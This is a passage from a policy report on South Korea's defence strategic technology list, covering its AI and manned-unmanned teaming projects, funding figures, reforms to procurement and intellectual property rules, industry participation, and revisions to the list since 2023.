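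Officials have a good reason for insisting on a link to weapons. According to a performance report cited by Kim and Jeong, about 29% of the core technology projects that ended between 2017 and 2022 had not contributed to any weapon, directly or indirectly. Excluding basic research, the figure was about 10%. *A Study to Improve the Weapon System Application Rate* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2024) treats the rate of use in weapons as an important measure of the programme and looks for ways to raise it. General AI research will tend to do badly on this measure, at least at first, even when it is useful.

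Je would begin by linking each technology on the list to the performance that future weapons will need. Kim and Jeong go further and want new technology to change the military's ideas about how to fight. As a deliberately fanciful example, they imagine a list that includes time travel. If the forces expected to have a time machine, they would buy fewer missile interceptors and more weapons to destroy launchers before they could fire. The risk is that the time machine might never work, and the forces would then still need the old plan. Kim and Jeong therefore suggest reviewing technical progress every year, whereas the Joint Chiefs rewrite their concept of future operations only every five years.

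The future-challenge programme does not require a planned weapon, but its 2023 budget was only about a third of the core technology programme's. Kim and Jeong also worry that it will repeat an old mistake. Planners once derived core technology projects from a classification of technologies, and some of the results were never used in a weapon because nobody had been clear about which weapon they were for.

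### AI projects in the core technology programme

Despite these difficulties, planners have included many AI projects. Soo-Gwan Kim counted 84 projects in manned-unmanned teaming, in addition to the 108 in the AI area. Together, the two areas made up 23% of the programme's projects and 22% of its funding.

| Technology | Projects | Total planned cost (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent battlefield recognition and judgement | 39 | 370 |
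| Intelligent integrated command decision | 17 | 161 |
| Smart force support | 6 | 50 |
| Defence AI platform | 46 | 514 |
| **AI area** | **108** | **1,095** |
| Manned-unmanned cooperation | 16 | 355 |
| Autonomous mission performance | 42 | 466 |
| Next-generation warrior platform | 26 | 161 |
| **Manned-unmanned teaming area** | **84** | **982** |

Kim's 22% is a share of the total planned cost of projects that last several years, including some that had not started, and it counts all of manned-unmanned teaming as AI-related, even the soldier's kit. It therefore does not show that the ministry had already met its AI targets. The AI area alone accounts for roughly 12% of the planned cost. This is still well above its share of the three programmes' spending in 2022, which suggests that planners expected AI to grow.

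Smart force support has only six projects, partly because of how the government divides the work. DAPA approves research for weapons, while the defence ministry has its own channel for support equipment. Kim thinks the ministry is probably funding similar work through that channel, and that total spending may be adequate. He warns that DAPA and the ministry could pay for the same research unless they compare their plans.

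Security is a more serious gap. Kim found only two kinds of project on protecting defence AI systems, one on basic encryption and one on secure communication modules. He argues that the military needs secure, encrypted networks before it can rely on AI, because an attacker who corrupts the training data can damage an AI system without touching the weapon that carries it.

### The ministry's remedies for AI projects

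Besides repeated development cycles and separate testing rules, the ministry wants to pay for data separately. The existing procedure focuses on designing and writing software, so AI teams have to find data after a project has begun. Under the new approach, officials would identify the data a project needs, include its cost in medium-term plans and collect it before research starts. A cloud platform planned for 2025 would let projects share the data.

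The separate development and testing rules would also apply to AI inside an otherwise conventional weapon. A new armoured vehicle could go through the usual tests while its target-recognition software followed a different procedure. The ministry planned to reconsider which military images need to be secret, allow researchers to use the commercial internet and write security guidance for AI.

These changes could help general AI research more than another funding target would. Many projects can use a shared dataset, and the ministry can pay for it without first choosing a weapon to develop. The ministry gave itself until the end of 2024 to improve the development procedures and review how it budgets for data. It did not make DAPA jointly responsible for either task, though DAPA oversees most of the projects that would have to follow the new procedures.

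### Measuring the result

The ministry's final measure of success is the survey that put South Korea at 79% of the American level in 2021. The country had reached 81% in 2015, when it also rose to joint ninth place, but then slipped back. It gained one percentage point overall in the thirteen years to 2021, and would have to gain eleven more in the following sixteen to reach the target of 90% by 2037.

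Lee reports a more recent result for ground unmanned systems, which are closely related to manned-unmanned teaming. In 2024 South Korea reached 82% of the American level, two points more than in 2021, and rose two places to fifth. This result covers only one type of equipment, so it does not show whether the country has improved overall. The estimate came from two rounds of questions put to fifteen specialists. With so few people, a two-point change could easily reflect a different panel or a few changed opinions.

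Lee attributes the improvement to national research investment and closer links between civilian and military technology, but the survey measured the level of technology and did not test what caused the change. The 2023 list is also an unlikely explanation, because a project that DAPA approved in late 2023 would normally have started in 2024, and its researchers would probably have spent little of their first year's budget by the time of the survey.

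The same problem will affect later surveys. South Korea's rank can rise because another country falls behind, and its percentage can fall even as its technology improves if the United States improves faster. The ministry also plans to reach sixth place partly by investing in weapons where the country is already strong, such as artillery, in which it ranked fourth in 2021. A better test of the list would compare progress in the listed technologies with progress in similar unlisted ones, accounting for the funding each had received before 2023.

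## Industry participation, legal status and revisions since 2023

### How companies and universities take part

Companies, universities and research institutes led 35.7% of South Korea's defence research projects in 2018 and 55.1% in 2022, according to the Ministry of National Defense. The current list cannot have caused this rise, because the ministry did not publish it until 2023. The percentages are based on the number of projects rather than their funding, so a small university study counts as much as a large development project.

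Changes to the rules from 2020 onwards probably helped, though the ministry gives no figures for the years in between. DAPA first published more of its plans. Its Core Technology Planning Document describes the technologies that future weapons will need and how DAPA intends to obtain them, but the public version had listed only the technologies' names. DAPA thought this was one reason so few outsiders took part. In July 2020, Yang reported that DAPA would distribute a fuller version, which would let a company see what others were already developing and what it could develop itself.

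The same month, Aju Daily reported that DAPA had revised its guidelines to organise research in packages of short and long projects, with universities, companies and private laboratories taking part. A small firm that makes one useful component can join a package without having to lead it. DAPA also said it would not penalise companies that failed to complete a project. The exemption matters in fields such as AI, where researchers often cannot know in advance whether a method will work.

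The largest changes came in April 2021 with the detailed rules under the Defence Science and Technology Innovation Promotion Act. Until then, companies had mostly done defence research under procurement contracts, which treat research much like a purchase. According to Yang's *Defense Intellectual Property Rights, Joint Ownership with Defense Industry Companies*, the new rules allowed more flexible agreements for three kinds of work: core technology projects, the exploratory stage of weapons development, and weapons projects under 50 billion won in which companies share the cost.

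The rules also let companies own the results jointly with the state. Previously, the state either kept the intellectual property or shared it only with non-profit bodies such as universities. DAPA followed up in May with guidelines that would let research agencies, universities and industry "jointly own and use" the intellectual property, according to Grevatt's *Seoul promotes greater co-operation in defence R&D*. Joint ownership is especially valuable to an AI company, which may want to sell a civilian version of the same software.

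After these reforms, the ministry wrote in the Basic Plan that the legal foundations were in place but that researchers still lacked practical measures that would make a noticeable difference to their work. It also wants public bodies to do the secret, unprofitable and long-term research, and private ones to commercialise technology and develop ordinary weapons. AI is hard to divide this way because private companies have much of the expertise, while much of the useful military data is secret.

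South Korea has also been slower than the United States to court companies from outside the defence industry. Nam, Hwang and Choi (2025) find in *A Comparative Analysis of Defense Industry Strategies among Major Countries* that the American strategy is to seek out start-ups and IT firms, while the South Korean plan for 2023–2027 concentrates on cooperation between large contractors and their suppliers and on making parts domestically. They point out that the South Korean plan is about a year older than the others they studied, which explains some of the difference.

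### The roadmap for sixty materials and components

In June 2024, DAPA and the industry ministry agreed on a roadmap for developing sixty materials and components in five fields: space, AI, manned-unmanned systems, robotics and semiconductors. Companies, universities, research institutes and the military had proposed 107 candidates. About thirty experts from ADD, KRIT, the Korea Electronics Technology Institute and other bodies chose the sixty, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Space, AI, Robots... Government Focuses Support on 60 Technologies*. They considered how far the country depended on imports, how secure supplies were and how much the wider economy would benefit.

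The roadmap overlaps with the ministry's list but is not a more detailed version of it. Both cover space, AI and manned-unmanned teaming. The ministry's list puts semiconductors under advanced materials, and robotics mostly under manned-unmanned teaming. The roadmap gave heavy weight to dependence on imports, which was not one of the ministry's four criteria. An ordinary component that only one foreign company makes could therefore rate highly under the roadmap's criteria but poorly under the ministry's.

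The government has named only a few of the sixty items, including materials for advanced aircraft engines, hybrid powertrains for tanks and radio modules for drones. The first two would fit more naturally under "propulsion" on the ministry's list than in any of the roadmap's five fields, so the fields' names are a poor guide to their contents.

The full list and the development plans are secret. Lee, in *Gov't to develop 60 key materials and technologies across advanced defense sectors*, quotes an industry ministry spokesperson who gave security as the reason. The secrecy is understandable, because a foreign military could learn a good deal from a list of parts that South Korea cannot make, but it conflicts with the openness that DAPA promised in 2020. A company outside the discussions cannot tell whether the government wants its product, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the sixty items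 concern AI.

### Systems proposed by companies

DAPA has also tried to let companies suggest whole weapon systems. Companies normally can't take part until the military has gone through a long process of deciding what it needs. Under the new scheme, they join when the military first reviews a requirement, according to GovConExec's *South Korea to Implement New Weapons Acquisition Model*. A company can propose a system and, if the military approves, discuss the system's capabilities and timetable. The company then submits a development plan, which becomes the basis for an acquisition project.

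This could help AI research that has no planned weapon behind it, since the core technology programme favours research that does. A company with a promising AI system could now ask the military to create a requirement for it. Companies may know better than the armed services what the technology can do, but they also have an interest in proposing what they already sell.

DAPA was still finalising the scheme in April 2025, according to The Defense Post's *S. Korea Eyes Faster Weapons Deployment With Bottom-Up Approach*. Later that year, GovConExec's *South Korea Picks Projects to Build Its Chip Production for Military Use* described it as already introduced. There are no known figures for how many proposals companies have made under the scheme or how many the military has accepted. The Defense Post also reported on a 2026 pitch day for innovative firms, which has no known connection with the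 scheme. The event featured ten projects recommended by two institutes, mostly unmanned vehicles.

A change to the law may speed up these and other projects. The Ministry of National Defense announced in May 2026 that from 1 July the military would combine three steps it had previously taken in turn: requesting a weapon, doing preliminary research and checking the requirement. Critics quoted by the Miami Herald in June said that planning, developing and deploying a weapon could take about fifteen years, which they considered unsuitable for AI and drones.

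### Je's criticism of the legal position

Je, the KRIT researcher, thinks the list needs a firmer legal basis. The law does not define defence strategic technologies, regulate how the ministry chooses them, or give them special treatment. Je argues that each new government can therefore announce a new list with little practical effect, and that officials may pass over a listed technology when no weapon needs it yet.

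Changes of government partly explain the revisions to the list. The lists of 2014, 2019 and 2023 came out under three different presidents, and the areas they covered changed each time. But South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term and the ministry must write a plan every five years, so most presidents would get a new list even if they took no interest in it. Work on the current list began in November 2021, under the government that lost power in May 2022.

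Je also thinks companies get too little for the trouble of doing defence research. They face more paperwork than in civilian research, project management designed for building weapons, rigid security rules and state ownership of the results. In return, the state usually pays the full cost of the research, and some participants in core technology projects get extra points when they bid to develop a weapon. The complaint about ownership is surprising, since the 2021 rules allow companies to share ownership. Companies may rarely get to do so in practice, but Je gives no figures.

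Je compares the defence list with two civilian ones, the science ministry's list of national strategic technologies and the industry ministry's list of national advanced strategic technologies (국가첨단전략기술). The industry ministry's list covers mass-production technology in semiconductors, displays, batteries and biotechnology. The table shows the position in 2024.

| | Defence list | Science ministry's list | Industry ministry's list |
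|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 30 technologies in 10 areas | 50 technologies in 12 areas | 17 technologies in 4 areas |
| Law | Promotion Act, which does not define the technologies | Special Act on the Fostering of National Strategic Technology | Special act on the competitiveness and protection of advanced strategic industries |
| Deciding body | Defense Acquisition Program Promotion Committee | National Strategic Technology Special Committee | Committee chaired by the prime minister |
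| Dedicated research projects | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adjustable company contributions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Faster approval of large projects | No | No | Yes |
| Tax relief | No | No | Yes |

The defence list has the weakest legal support, but some of the civilian benefits would do little for defence research. A company gains nothing from a lower contribution to research costs if the state already pays them all. Tax relief is most useful to companies investing in factories, such as chip and battery makers, and less useful to a university department or a young AI firm with no profits to tax. Faster approval could help more. Under the industry ministry's law, officials can give a project priority in the preliminary feasibility review, which checks whether large public projects are worth their cost, or exempt it from the review.

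### Would Je's remedies work?

Je has drafted an amendment to the Promotion Act's decree. It would let the defence minister select defence strategic technologies by essentially the same four criteria the ministry used in 2022. The minister would also have to publish the procedures for selecting, changing and removing technologies.

The amendment would make the process more open but do little to stop a new government from changing the list. The minister could consider any other matter that seemed necessary, and the draft sets no minimum time for a technology to stay on the list. The cabinet can also amend a decree without a vote in the National Assembly. Even a statute offers limited protection, since the science ministry reorganised its own list in 2026, less than three years after the law behind it took effect.

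Je's second proposal is to reserve part of the research budget for the list, give listed technologies priority in planning and let several teams work on the same problem in parallel. Parallel teams would suit AI, because trying several methods is often the quickest way to find one that works. A reserved budget is less convincing as long as officials can meet it by relabelling projects. According to Je, the US defence department reported spending $32.3 billion on its fourteen critical technologies in fiscal 2023, and planned to increase the transfer of that technology into use by 5% a year until 2026. South Korea could add a similar yearly report, which would make relabelling easier to spot.

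The third proposal, lighter management, is probably the most useful to researchers. Je would apply the rules for civilian government research to projects on listed technologies, which would reduce paperwork. This would help a small AI company whether or not the law defined the list, but a team working with secret sensor data would still need a secure network and clearance.

A stable list would give companies and universities more confidence to invest. A university needs several years to set up a doctoral programme and train its first graduates, and would hesitate to start if the subject might lose its priority before they finished. But a fixed list could go out of date, particularly in AI. The task force finished choosing the technologies in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

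The broad headings reduce this risk. Officials could place research on language models under command decision support or the defence AI platform without changing the list. The detailed roadmaps and research projects are likely to go out of date much sooner than the headings. The ministry keeps the headings for the life of the plan and has DAPA adjust the priorities among them each year. This is a sensible compromise for AI, but it gives companies only part of the certainty Je wants for them. They know AI will remain a priority for several years, but not how much money it will receive next year.

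### Changes since 2023

No known amendment to the Promotion Act or its decree adopts Je's definition. The decree changed on 1 July 2026, but the amendment concerned exports. Yoon (2026), in *South Korea extends export license exemption for defense maintenance parts*, reports that it cut the time DAPA has to approve technology transfer contracts from two months to one and removed the approval requirement for some repeat exports of spare parts.

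Other bills address some of Je's complaints without using the list. In April 2026, the National Assembly's defence committee passed a bill to help small and medium-sized defence companies pay for research staff and testing (Ministry of National Defense, *Will Spare No Effort to Ensure Smooth Implementation of Legislation*, 2026). At the same meeting, it approved heavier penalties for leaking defence technology: at least three years in prison or a fine of up to 6.5 billion won. The defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, had promised researchers at ADD that month to lower unnecessary institutional barriers (Ministry of National Defense, *Lower Barriers and Ensure Conditions for Unhindered Research*, 2026).

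The committee also passed a bill that would create a basic plan, a promotion committee and research support for defence semiconductors. Je wanted similar measures for the whole list, but the bill covers only one part of it. It still needed the approval of the full Assembly. In July, the science ministry, the industry ministry and DAPA put forward a joint strategy for making defence chips in South Korea, according to Newspim's *국방반도체, '자립형 생태계'로 키운다* (2026). DAPA had already selected five chip projects in 2025, including chips for small satellites and radar modules for drones.

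The government that took office in June 2025 has given AI a more senior place in the defence ministry by creating a post of assistant minister to support the development and use of AI and other advanced technology. In early 2026 the Ministry of National Defense proposed giving the assistant minister a seat on the Defense Acquisition Program Promotion Committee, in place of the director-general for force policy. That committee reviews the Basic Plan, so an official responsible for AI would help review the next list.

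In June 2026, the new government's defence and industry ministries named AI, drones and advanced aircraft engines as the main sources of future growth in the defence industry, according to 이데일리's *AI·드론·항공엔진까지…정부, '첨단 방산' 총력전 나선다* (2026). All three already fit under the 2023 headings. Kim Kwanyong (2026) writes in *"Korea's Defense Industry Is Irreplaceable" Declaration* that DAPA's August report to the president included a rapid acquisition system for AI and drones.

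The civilian policies that guided the defence list have changed more. The Basic Plan followed the science ministry's fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, meant to run from 2023 to 2027. The ministry has since finalised a sixth plan for 2026–2030, with more than 200 trillion won of public research funding, according to Quantum Computing Report. The new plan begins two years before the old one was due to end, which lends some support to Je's worry about changes of government.

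In June 2026, the science ministry also presented a new version of the national strategic technologies, with 55 technologies in 10 sectors instead of 50 in 12. Officials had gathered 513 technologies from four laws and regulations and sorted them into 19 common categories before settling on the final groups, according to Korea Economic Daily's *South Korea Recasts Strategic Technology Priorities*. They want all ministries to be able to use the new system. The government plans to choose key projects around the end of 2026. These projects will get priority for research funding and require smaller contributions from companies. Digital Today reports that the government had planned to spend 8.6 trillion won on research into national strategic technologies in 2026.

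The reorganisation does not change the defence list, but the ministry's comparison of the two lists in the Basic Plan is now out of date. The two lists are also easier to confuse now that both have ten main headings.

The ten defence areas probably still stand, although no known document from the new government confirms it. DAPA still used the term "defence strategic technology" in a letter dated 24 August 2026, which asked what new master's and doctoral programmes the defence industry needed. The letter gave defence strategic technology as one of the fields DAPA had in mind, but did not list the ten areas. The latest known documents that use all ten are ADD's call for research topics in March 2024 and Je's article in June 2024. The ministry must write its next Basic Plan by 2028, and can replace the areas then without changing any law.
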